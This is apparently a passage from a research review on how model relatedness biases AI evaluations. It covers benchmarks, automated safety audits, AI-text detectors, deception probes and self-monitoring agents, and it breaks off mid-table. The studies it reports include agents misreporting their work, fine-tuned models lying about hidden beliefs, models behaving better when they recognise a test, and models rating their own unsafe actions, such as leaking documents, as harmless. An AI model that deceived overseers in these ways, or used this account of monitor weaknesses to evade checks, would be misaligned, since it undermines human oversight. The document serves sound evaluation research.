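To reduce self-bias, Yuan and colleagues developed Silencer, a method in which several question-writing models check and combine each other's work. In attribute integration, each model draws on all the models' lists of topics and other question features. In cross paraphrase, a randomly chosen model rewords each question. In label calibration, the model that wrote a question sees all the models' answers and reconsiders its own. The researchers tested these steps separately and together, then pooled the questions into one test. They also added commonsense reasoning as a third subject.

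| Method | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Attribute integration | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Cross paraphrase | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Label calibration | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, pooled with weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

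The uncorrected figures differ from the earlier averages because the researchers used a larger set of reference models. Label calibration reduced the bias most on MMLU-Pro and commonsense questions, but cross paraphrase reduced it slightly more in mathematics.

Pooling accounts for most of the reduction. Much of its effect is dilution, because a model that wrote one-seventh of the questions can benefit from its own authorship on only that seventh. But questions by its relatives still favour it. If three of the seven writers are related, three-sevenths of the questions each one answers were written by itself or a relative.

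Silencer's weighting could make this worse, because it gives more weight to writers whose tests rank models much as the pooled test does. A group of related writers has a large influence on the pooled result, so their tests may agree with it because they share a bias. Yuan and colleagues measured each model's bias on its own questions, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

The full method did make the tests more useful, though it used about 30% more tokens. The correlation between models' results on the model-written tests and their results on the human-made ones rose from 0.79 to 0.94 in mathematics, from 0.68 to 0.83 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.65 to 0.81 on commonsense questions.

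### Automated audits

Safety researchers also use models to write and run whole test conversations. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for doing this, in October 2025. A researcher supplies a short instruction, such as to find out whether a target model will deceive its user. An auditor model then plans a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception.

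In these audits, relatedness could raise or lower the target's score. An auditor might fail to generate situations that related models handle badly, which would make a related target look safer. Or it might be especially good at provoking related models, which would make the target look worse. The judge may add its own bias, as judges do when they score student models trained on data from related models.

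Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each auditor ran 181 scenarios on every target and each judge scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, and both belong to families that supplied an auditor and a judge. Anthropic averaged the scores across auditors and judges, which limits the influence of any one family, but readers can't tell from the averages whether the Claude judge, for instance, gave Claude models safer scores than the other judges did.

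Other researchers have used one model as both auditor and judge. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 for both, running 1,500 audits of GPT-4.1 and 1,500 of each of four fine-tuned versions. The relationship matters less in that study because it compares versions of the same model. If GPT-5.5 scores all of them one point too low, the differences between them don't change.

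Anthropic handed development of Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026 so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. This reduces the conflict of interest when a company tests its own models with its own tool, but the auditor and judge can still be related to the target. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* lists separate roles for the scenario writer, auditor, target and judge, so users can choose models from different families.

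### How the choice of auditor affects Bloom

Bloom began as a separate Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) used it to test 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and instructed sabotage. Claude Opus 4.1 interpreted each behaviour's description, wrote the scenarios, ran the conversations and judged them.

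To check the judging, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75). Gupta and colleagues note that they had refined the judging instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved the two models' results. Good overall agreement also doesn't rule out family bias, because a judge could rank the transcripts much as people do and still score every Claude transcript slightly too low.

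When four models wrote questions to test for political bias, the slant of the questions clearly depended on which model wrote them. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral, Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's, and Kimi K2 wrote significantly more questions with a conservative slant.

The results also depended on which model ran the conversations. Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to show certain quirks, then had four models run the same scenarios on the altered and ordinary versions. One quirk was to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the two versions' scores differed by about one point out of ten, compared with about six points for the other models. Opus 4.1 was the best of the four at separating altered from ordinary models across the three quirks tested.

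Opus 4.1 may be a better auditor in general, or it may be better specifically at drawing out quirks in other Claude models. All the targets were Claude models and Opus 4.1 was always the judge, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Running the same scenarios on altered GPT models would show whether Opus 4.1 kept its lead.

### Recognising a relative's scenario

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes an audit too reassuring. If models more easily recognise test scenarios written by related models, a related auditor would make this problem worse. No published experiment appears to have compared how often models recognise test scenarios from related and unrelated writers.

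Gupta and colleagues' results are suggestive at most. Opus 4.1 wrote all the scenarios, and only four of the 16 targets repeatedly said they might be in a test. Three were Claude models (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), but the fourth was Grok 4, from another developer. The three Claude models were newer than Opus 4.1, and newer models may be better at recognising tests, whoever writes them, and may also be more likely to say so.

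Anthropic made Petri's scenarios harder to recognise as tests by rewriting the instructions with more concrete detail and adding a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested fell by a median of 47%. It fell by 22% with the rewritten instructions alone and by 37% with the classifier alone. The changes addressed cues that any target model could notice, such as implausible user behaviour, and the results don't show how much of the remaining awareness depends on which model wrote the scenario.

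The Petri 2.0 transcripts could provide a first answer, because a Claude auditor and a GPT auditor each tested both Claude and GPT models. As in the two-by-two example with monitors, researchers could compare how often the target mentions being tested in related and unrelated pairs of auditor and target. This would miss any target that recognised a test without mentioning it.

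## Detectors of AI-written text tested on related generators

Text detectors are in one way a simpler case than judges or auditors, because researchers generate the model-written texts themselves and so know the correct labels without relying on anyone's opinion.

Relatedness could inflate a detector's test score in different ways, depending on the kind of detector. A trained classifier is built from labelled examples of human writing and of text by known generators, so leakage can come through the training data if a model related to those generators writes the test text. A likelihood-based detector needs no examples of AI-written text. It uses a language model, called the scoring model, to calculate how probable a text is, on the theory that AI-written text is more predictable than human writing. Any leakage comes through the scoring model, which may assign especially high probability to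 text from a related model.

### One generator for training and testing

In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested detectors on short social-media posts about disasters. They took 3,000 real posts and had a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B write a new post from the facts in each. They also made a lightly proofread version of every human post and a more emotional version of every AI post. OSM-Det, an existing classifier for social media, had an AUROC of 0.521 on this test, barely better than guessing. Its AUROC rose to 0.817 after the researchers trained a new final layer for it on posts about other disasters.

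The researchers split the data by disaster, so no disaster appeared in both the training and the test sets. This did not prevent leakage, because the same Qwen generator wrote the AI posts in both sets and the researchers processed both in the same way. Some of the retrained detector's improvement came from traces of that processing. For example, a stray retweet marker remained in 11% of the AI posts and almost none of the human ones. A classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length and hashtags, had an AUROC of 0.784 at separating the original human posts from the plain AI posts. The retrained detector's AUROC on the same comparison was 0.733, and it fell to 0.594 when the researchers removed the traces and trained it again.

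### Testing on a new family

Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, kept whole model families out of the training data. They sorted 20 mostly older models from a public benchmark into seven categories, trained each classifier on six and tested it on the seventh. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 97%, compared with 50% for guessing. They compared a plain BERT classifier and their own classifier with GLTR, a 2019 likelihood-based method that doesn't learn from examples of AI-written text.

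| Category tested | BERT classifier | Pu and colleagues' classifier | GLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9% | 68.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT | 78.6% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| OPT | 82.1% | 89.1% | 75.1% |
| LLaMA | 83.1% | 88.0% | 75.1% |
| GLM | 92.4% | 94.1% | 77.8% |
| BigScience | 96.4% | 96.7% | 86.6% |
| EleutherAI | 96.7% | 97.2% | 80.2% |

Distance in lineage doesn't explain this range well. Every category was new to the classifiers tested on it, yet the BERT classifier did far better on GLM than on FLAN-T5. The order of difficulty was almost the same for GLTR, which had no training generators. FLAN-T5 was also the hardest category for all eight methods in the study. Some generators therefore seem harder to detect in general, which is different from inflation. To measure how much unfamiliarity itself lowers performance, researchers would need to retrain the same classifier with the seventh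 category included.

Increasing the number of training categories from two to five, with the total fixed at 12,000 texts, raised the BERT classifier's accuracy from 73% to 78% on OPT and from 51% to 58% on FLAN-T5. Pu and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied training data, but a larger set of categories is also more likely to include one that resembles the test category.

### Differences within one family

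*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) reports results that general difficulty can't explain. Seven OpenAI models each wrote 400 essays on two questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Hao trained a separate classifier for each model on 300 of its essays and 100 human-written essays. The classifiers' features measured how predictable each essay and its sentences were to GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model.

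Five of the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-o1 and GPT-o3-mini) formed a cluster. A classifier trained on any one of them detected the others' essays with an AUROC above 0.8, and in many cases above 0.9. Classifiers trained on GPT-o4-mini or GPT-5 worked well on each other's essays but poorly on those of the five clustered models. Classifiers trained on the clustered models also generally performed poorly on essays from GPT-o4-mini and GPT-5.

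Classifiers trained on essays from GPT-o4-mini or GPT-5 detected that model's essays very well, so detection depended on the match between the training generator and the test generator. All seven models belong to one family, so family membership can't explain the differences between them. GPT-o4-mini and GPT-5 may share a base model or training data that the others lack, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to check this. The model names don't explain the grouping either, because GPT-o3-mini is in the cluster and GPT-o4-mini is not.

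A classifier trained on essays from all seven models detected essays from each one very well. But the training and test essays answered the same two questions, so the classifier may do worse on essays about other subjects. Hao expects even larger gaps between models from different companies.

### When family is a poor guide

Other studies suggest that a change of company doesn't always make detection harder. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on measurable features of writing, such as sentence length and punctuation. One learned from the PAN dataset, whose AI texts came from GPT-4o and from models that competitors had entered in a detection contest. Another learned from the COLING dataset, which includes text by GPT, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Claude models. The researchers then tested both on 2,038 texts by newer models.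 These are the shares that each classifier mistook for human writing:

| Generator | Trained on PAN | Trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The PAN classifier did by far the worst on GPT-5.2, the generator it should have detected best if a shared family made detection easier. GPT-5.2 isn't hard for every detector, since the COLING classifier missed few of its texts. But that result is weak evidence of accuracy, because the test contained no human writing and a classifier that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. On 10,000 texts from its own benchmark, the COLING classifier wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%. The PAN classifier wrongly flagged 6% of the human texts in its own benchmark.

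The COLING classifier relied most on the number of paragraphs and treated a single paragraph as a sign of AI writing. With cues like this, a new model's formatting can affect detection more than its relatedness to the models that generated the training data.

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, 2026) looked for stylistic patterns that could explain such failures. They trained each classifier on text from one of seven models and tested it on text from all seven. The classifiers were nearly perfect on text from the model they were trained on. Those trained on Qwen or Solar text did poorly on Llama text, while results for other combinations were more stable. Qwen and Solar come from different developers, but their text is similar in style and differs from Llama's.

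The researchers measured 80 features of the texts and checked which ones correlated with changes in accuracy. For classifiers built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, the strongest correlation was with the share of past-tense verbs (0.42). For those built on RoBERTa, another relative, it was with the frequency of "it" (0.39). Some of the 80 features would correlate with accuracy by chance, but 15 for DeBERTa and 28 for RoBERTa passed a strict correction for this. The subject matter had a larger effect than the generator. Classifiers trained on scientific abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news articles, even though the same model had written both.

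Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, compared transfer within and between families more directly. They trained simple classifiers on text from each of five models and tested them on text from the other four. For the type of classifier that transferred best, AUROC on unfamiliar models ranged from 0.818, for training on Llama 2 and testing on Llama 3.1, to 0.941, for training on Qwen2.5-7B and testing on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both pairs share a family name, but only the Qwen models belong to the same series, so closer descent may still help transfer. Two pairs are too few to establish this.

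The researchers also tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers on the same five models. The RoBERTa detector's AUROC was at least 0.976 on every model's answers to similar questions, so its performance dropped very little on unfamiliar generators. They then measured how far each model's text was from ChatGPT's in the internal representation of one of the detectors. Greater distance was associated with a smaller loss of AUROC, with correlations between −0.30 and −0.44 depending on the measure and the dataset. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, and each was based on only five models. This is weak evidence that distant models are easier to detect, and it doesn't support the idea that they are harder to detect.

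### Scoring a relative's text

Likelihood-based detectors often start from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the scoring model. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

If the scoring model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This is equivalent to having 2.8 equally likely choices at every step. Low perplexity counts as a sign of AI writing.

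Some texts are improbable under a language model because of their subject rather than their author, and newer methods try to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT takes the log-probability of the text's tokens, subtracts the average expected for tokens sampled from a reference model, and divides the result by the expected standard deviation. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity under one model by a measure of how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first.

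The first cross-detection studies, in 2023, reached different conclusions about whether a related scoring model helps. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues) found that its method worked best when the scoring model had also written the text. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah and colleagues) found that small scoring models did better across many generators, and that sharing the generator's training data was not critical. For example, OPT-125M detected ChatGPT's text with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.45 for the much larger GPT-J.

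*CrisisFake* is a more recent test of the same question. Zhou and Zhan ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with pairs of models from five families, and also asked models from four of the families directly whether a person or an AI had written each post. A Qwen model had written all the AI posts. These are the AUROCs:

| Family of scoring model | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
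| Qwen | 0.421 | 0.417 | 0.402 |
| Mistral | 0.435 | 0.429 | 0.413 |
| Llama | 0.455 | 0.451 | 0.421 |
| Falcon | 0.492 | 0.492 | not tested |
| Gemma | 0.517 | 0.491 | 0.517 |

Qwen came last with all three methods. This counts against a simple advantage for related scoring models, but it doesn't show that relatedness hurts detection. Every family was close to chance or below it, so there was hardly any detection skill to inflate. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rank AI posts as more human than the human ones. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.421 into 0.579, so Qwen separated the two groups more strongly than any other family did, but in the wrong direction.

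The way the researchers made the posts may have contributed to this. They fine-tuned the generator on about 60,000 examples to write like a social-media user, which could have removed some of Qwen's usual writing patterns. Qwen also proofread half of the human texts, though it left about half of those unchanged. The posts were very short, averaging 13 to 17 words. Above all, the researchers used only one generator. If the Qwen scoring models did just as badly on posts by a Llama model, the cause would be the scoring models and not their relationship to the generator.

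Baidya and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-Neo to measure the perplexity of answers by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B. GPT-2 comes from OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, while GPT-Neo comes from EleutherAI and has no documented descent from either generator. Because both models scored both generators' answers, the tests allow a rough crossed comparison.

| Scoring model | AUROC on ChatGPT's answers | AUROC on Mistral's answers | Difference |
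|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.003 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.020 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.892 | 0.931 | −0.039 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.900 | 0.926 | −0.026 |

GPT-Neo's differences show how much easier or harder ChatGPT's answers are for an unrelated scoring model of similar size. Subtracting them from GPT-2's differences gives an inflation of about −0.02 for the small models and −0.01 for the large ones. Sharing a developer with the generator gave GPT-2 no advantage. However, GPT-2 is much older than ChatGPT, so the two are at most distantly related, and a more closely related model might do better.

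*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) applies likelihood scoring to whole collections of text so that developers can screen them for AI writing before training on them. One of its three measures is how much three small scoring models (a distilled GPT-2, Pythia-70M and OPT-125M) disagree about the predictability of each document. The researchers expect the models to disagree less about AI-written text. When they held out whole generator families, the combined score ranked collections by their level of contamination almost as well as before.

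Holding out a model family gives limited information about relatedness here, because the method takes its baseline from human text alone and so depends little on what is removed. A more direct test would vary how closely the scoring models are related to the generators. The researchers had planned to vary the scoring models but had not yet done so. Their experiments were also small, with as few as 15 documents in a reference sample, so a modest gain or loss would be hard to distinguish from chance.

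### Asking a model about its own text

When researchers detect AI-written text by asking a model who wrote it, relatedness could lower the score, because the model may classify writing that resembles its own as natural and therefore human. Baidya and colleagues conclude that this happens. Mistral-7B wrote one of their two sets of AI answers, and its AUROC as a detector was between 0.363 and 0.540. They infer that a model can't reliably detect its own output, and that tests on text from the same model family will underestimate a detector's performance.

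The evidence for this is thin. The study gives detailed results for seven other models used in this way but not for Mistral, so Mistral has no separate score on ChatGPT's answers for comparison. Mistral may just be a poor detector. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which isn't related to Mistral, scored an AUROC of only 0.521 on the same Mistral answers. A technical error is also possible. Llama-2-13B at first scored as low as 0.363 but reached 0.81 after the researchers corrected how they asked the question and read the answer.

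The detailed results include one related pair, GPT-4o-mini and ChatGPT. GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of 0.847 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.909 on Mistral's, a gap of 0.062 in the direction the researchers would predict. But Qwen2.5-14B, which has no documented link to ChatGPT, had almost the same gap (0.669 and 0.729). ChatGPT's answers may simply be harder for some models to recognise.

### Isolating the effect of relatedness

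These studies don't support a single figure for how much relatedness inflates a detector's score. The essay study shows that a trained classifier's score can depend heavily on how well the training and test generators match, but the family name doesn't reliably show which generators match. For likelihood-based detectors, the 2026 results show no advantage from a shared family, and the only estimate of the effect, a rough one, is slightly negative. There could still be a larger positive effect between close relatives, since DetectGPT did best on the scoring model's own text and the later studies tested few close pairs.

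A study of trained classifiers could start with the texts that Xia and colleagues already collected. Their seven generators include three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two Llama models: Llama-3.3-70B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's responses. Researchers could check whether classifiers transfer better within each group than between groups, after allowing for how hard each generator's text is to detect.

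Separating leakage through a detector's base model from leakage through its training data would require new detectors. Researchers could fine-tune two classifiers from a Qwen model and two from a Llama model, train one of each pair on Qwen text and the other on Llama text, and test all four on new text from both families. If the Qwen-based classifiers did relatively better on Qwen text regardless of their training text, the advantage would come from the base model. If the classifiers trained on Qwen text did relatively better on it regardless of their base model, the advantage would come from the training data.

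For likelihood-based detectors, the study would pair each of several similar-sized scoring models with generators at several degrees of relatedness, from the same model to an unrelated one. The generators should answer the same prompts at similar lengths, and the researchers should process all the texts in the same way and compare them with the same human writing. The study would also need many generators, because thousands of texts from five models give precise scores for those five but only five cases for learning how relatedness affects detection.

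## Monitors and probes tested on related models' behaviour

Monitors are harder to test than text detectors because real harmful behaviour is scarce and developers usually have to prompt a model to produce it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe this problem for lie detectors in *Did you lie?*. Nobody has examples of the case that may matter most, a highly capable model with hidden aims of its own, so every test has to estimate performance on that case from other examples.

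Harmful transcripts made in this way also share the generator's style and the way it portrays deception. If the generator writes all its liars as evasive, few will lie in confident detail. The prompt template affects the transcripts too, so if one prompt produces the harmful transcripts and another the harmless ones, any difference in tone or length between the two sets will correlate with the labels. *UniGuard* (2026), which trains safety classifiers for agents, used an uncensored model to write much of its data because ordinary models might refuse. It warns that the data may reflect biases of that model, of the source datasets and of the kinds of failure named in the prompts.

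### Probes on prompted deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much a probe's score depends on a match between its training and test data. They used ten deception datasets, all with answers from Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

They compared these probes with a standard one trained on simple factual statements. The model receives each statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive, and the probe learns to use the model's activations to tell the two cases apart. This probe averaged 0.689 on the same ten datasets. On one dataset, where prompts pressure the model to contradict facts it otherwise states correctly, it scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

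Lineage can't explain this gap, because the same Gemma model wrote all the answers and supplied all the activations. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the set of factual statements explained 2.5%. Using the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose those pairs after seeing the results.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined what deception probes learn. They split the activations of a Llama model into separate directions and read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each. The directions a probe relied on most seemed to encode surface features of its training source. Other directions encoded the difference between honesty and deception more abstractly and transferred better to new datasets.

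Synthetic training data doesn't always have this effect. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations using synthetic examples, and the probes still averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data. Such probes may transfer to real data more easily than deception probes, because high stakes usually show in the subject of a conversation, whereas a lie can look just like an honest answer.

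A control from a different kind of experiment could measure how much the generator's traces contribute. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked monitors to pick the true account of a conversation from a line-up. A model had written the true account and then edited it into false ones, so the edits themselves might give away the answer. Denamganaï therefore also ran each monitor with its evidence shuffled between conversations, and counted only the improvement over that floor:

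gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A monitor that scores 0.70 with the right evidence and 0.40 with shuffled evidence has gained 0.30 out of a possible 0.60, or 50%. In a deception test, researchers could pair each agent's final report with the tool records of another task. A monitor that still separated honest from deceptive reports would be using something other than the evidence.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

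Test data may be misleading even when the model that generated it is almost the same as the model in use. Cooney, Africa and Irving compared lies that models told on instruction with lies that models had learned through fine-tuning. For the instructed lies, they asked a model trivia questions it could answer correctly and added one of 64 instructions that lead to lying or one of 64 that encourage honesty. For the trained lies, they fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately implanted flaw. One believes that its user is female but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers checked that each organism's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

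Three of their four detectors didn't read this reasoning. These three had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies by the original Qwen models, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the organisms fine-tuned from those models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, and chance is 0.5. The fourth detector, a judge that read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the organisms, partly because the researchers had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed the belief.

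The organisms are derived directly from the models that told the prompted lies, so close relatedness was not enough to prevent the score from dropping. Some of the drop may come from the difference in subject, since one test covers trivia and the other covers the model's own behaviour.

The same study shows that a detection rate can change substantially even when the data stay the same. The standard probe in Natarajan and colleagues' comparison comes from earlier work that reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

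### Monitors that judge their own actions

Some agents monitor their own actions, such as a coding agent that writes a patch and then decides whether it is safe to merge. Developers often test such a monitor on a fixed set of patches from elsewhere. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that such tests can overstate how well the monitor works, because models judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own.

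The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, keeping the action fixed and changing where it appeared. In the baseline, a user's message in a new conversation contained the patch. In a second format, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same response. The researchers separately varied whether the model had actually written the patch. Items the monitored model produced itself are called on-policy, and items from another model or a person are called off-policy.

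For code correctness, the models wrote patches for real software issues and rated them out of 10, and the software's own tests showed which patches worked. These are the AUROCs for telling working patches from failing ones:

| Where the patch appeared | Model's own patches | Another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 | not reported |
| In the model's earlier message | 0.92 | 0.99 |
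| In the same response as the rating | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The models raised their ratings mostly for patches that failed, which is why the ranking got worse. A developer who tested the second or third format on another model's patches would expect an AUROC of 0.99 and get about 0.9 in use. A threshold chosen on those patches would also let through more bad code than intended.

The effect was larger in some safety tests. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and asked for something unsafe, such as code open to database attacks. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after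 leaking them itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Shared style doesn't explain this, because the models' own patches had the same style in a new conversation, where the AUROC was 0.99. Telling a model that it had written a patch also made little difference, typically less than half a point out of 10. The effect depended on the patch's place in the conversation, and occurred mainly when the model really had written the patch. Khullar and colleagues think models recognise their own answers in some way, so familiar text may still help to trigger the effect.

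Being from the same family seems to matter much less than being the same model. When the researchers had models rate one another's patches as if they had written them themselves, the inflated ratings occurred mostly when a model rated a patch it had actually written. The other pairings included models from the same family, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

The two columns of the AUROC comparison may come from different monitors. According to the paper's text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the monitor in both, but according to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, some of the gap between the columns could reflect a difference in the monitors' skill. This wouldn't affect the drop within the first column. In off-policy tests, the direction of the effect varied between models. When the researchers presented essays as the models' own, Claude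 3.5 Haiku became more lenient by 0.74 points, while Gemma 3 27B became harsher by 2.42.

Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias. A simple remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating, although this costs more because the model has to process the material again.

### Lie detectors trained on other models' answers

The choice between on-policy and off-policy data also matters when developers train a detector. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes to choose which of a model's answers should get expensive human review during training. Their off-policy data was DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples with truthful and deceptive answers written by people or leading commercial models. For on-policy data, they had the Llama model being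 trained write its own truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts.

One probe learned from off-policy answers and another from on-policy answers, and the researchers tested each on both kinds. Each probe read the activations of the same Llama model, so differences between them had to come from the training data, not the base model.

False-alarm rates were lowest when detectors were trained and tested on off-policy answers. AUROC was then above 0.98, and for all but the smallest models the detectors flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers while catching 90% of lies. The rates were highest when detectors trained on off-policy answers were tested on the model's own (on-policy) answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, with the threshold set to catch nearly all lies, such a detector flagged more than half of the truthful answers. At 70 billion parameters, a detector trained on the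 model's own answers did almost as badly on off-policy ones, but its false-alarm rate on the model's own answers stayed low at detection rates up to 90%.

At the larger size, a match between the two sources therefore helped in both directions, which is the pattern that leakage through training data would produce. Relatedness is only one possible cause, though. The detectors may have reacted to length and format, since the DolusChat answers are terse, while Llama's are longer and follow instructions less reliably. Despite the false alarms from the mismatch, the four combinations led to trained models with similar rates of undetected deception at 70 billion parameters.

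Changing the dataset caused a similar drop in performance. Detectors trained on MASK, a set of prompts that pressure models to lie, wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful DolusChat answers when the researchers used Qwen models and set the threshold to catch 90% of lies.

### Probes that read another model's transcripts

A probe needs activations, which outsiders can't get from a closed model. Researchers can instead feed its transcripts to an open model and probe that model as it reads. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, did this for agents that misreport their work. They gave nine models everyday tasks under pressure, such as a conflicting order from an authority, and checked each agent's report against the record of what it had done. They then replayed transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and tested the probes on transcripts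 by Gemini models:

| Type of deception | AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit false claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any type | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Only 37 transcripts contained explicit false claims, so 56.8% is 21 transcripts and 18.9% is 7. Detection rates are per transcript, but false-alarm rates are per turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent from turn to turn, a rate of 2% per turn would flag about 28% of honest 16-turn transcripts (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

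GLM and Gemini have no documented link, so leakage through the base model is unlikely. Leakage through the training data is possible, because Gemini 3.8 Flash both wrote synthetic dialogues used to train the probes and judged which real transcripts were deceptive. GPT-4o similarly supplied both training examples and test labels for McKenzie and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues reported probe results only for Gemini's transcripts, but they already have most of the material for a direct test of relatedness. Their judge found 66 deceptive transcripts by GLM 5.3 FlashX, 62 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running the same probes on any of these transcripts not used for training would change the generator's family while keeping the monitor fixed. People would also have to label a sample, because the judge is a Gemini model.

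A replayed transcript contains only text, but a probe on the model that wrote it might also detect that model's internal state as it lied. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) separates the effects of text and internal state by giving each transcript to both a model fine-tuned to lie and its base model. If a detector distinguishes lies from honest answers only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it is responding to that model's state, because the text is identical. This advantage isn't leakage if the probe will monitor the same model in use.

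Two other studies moved probes from one model to another. In *Rift* (2026), deception probes transferred between model families, but transfer was more fragile once the researchers matched prompt lengths, which suggests that the probes had partly relied on length. *The Model's Tell* (2026) tested probes that detect attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Transfer was consistently strong between sizes within several series, including Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and good between many pairs of models from different families. Moving a probe changes the model whose internals it reads, so these results show how similar the models' internal signals are, not how a fixed monitor responds to transcripts from a new generator.

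### Safety classifiers trained on synthetic data

No published study appears to have tested the same safety classifier while changing only the family of the model that generated the test data. Pramod and colleagues' benchmark instead compares monitors from several families on data from one generator. The nearest substitute is a comparison of a classifier's results on its own test set and on one from outside sources.

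*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes classifiers that detect attacks on AI agents. The developers built them on Qwen3.5 models and trained them on examples generated by 74 open models. They produced one test with the same pipeline as the training examples, but used new prompt templates and removed near-copies of those examples. They adapted a second test from five public benchmarks. The table compares their largest classifier with AgentDoG1.5-FG, the strongest competitor on both tests. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published figures.

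| | Own test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard, F1 | 96.95 | 91.29 |
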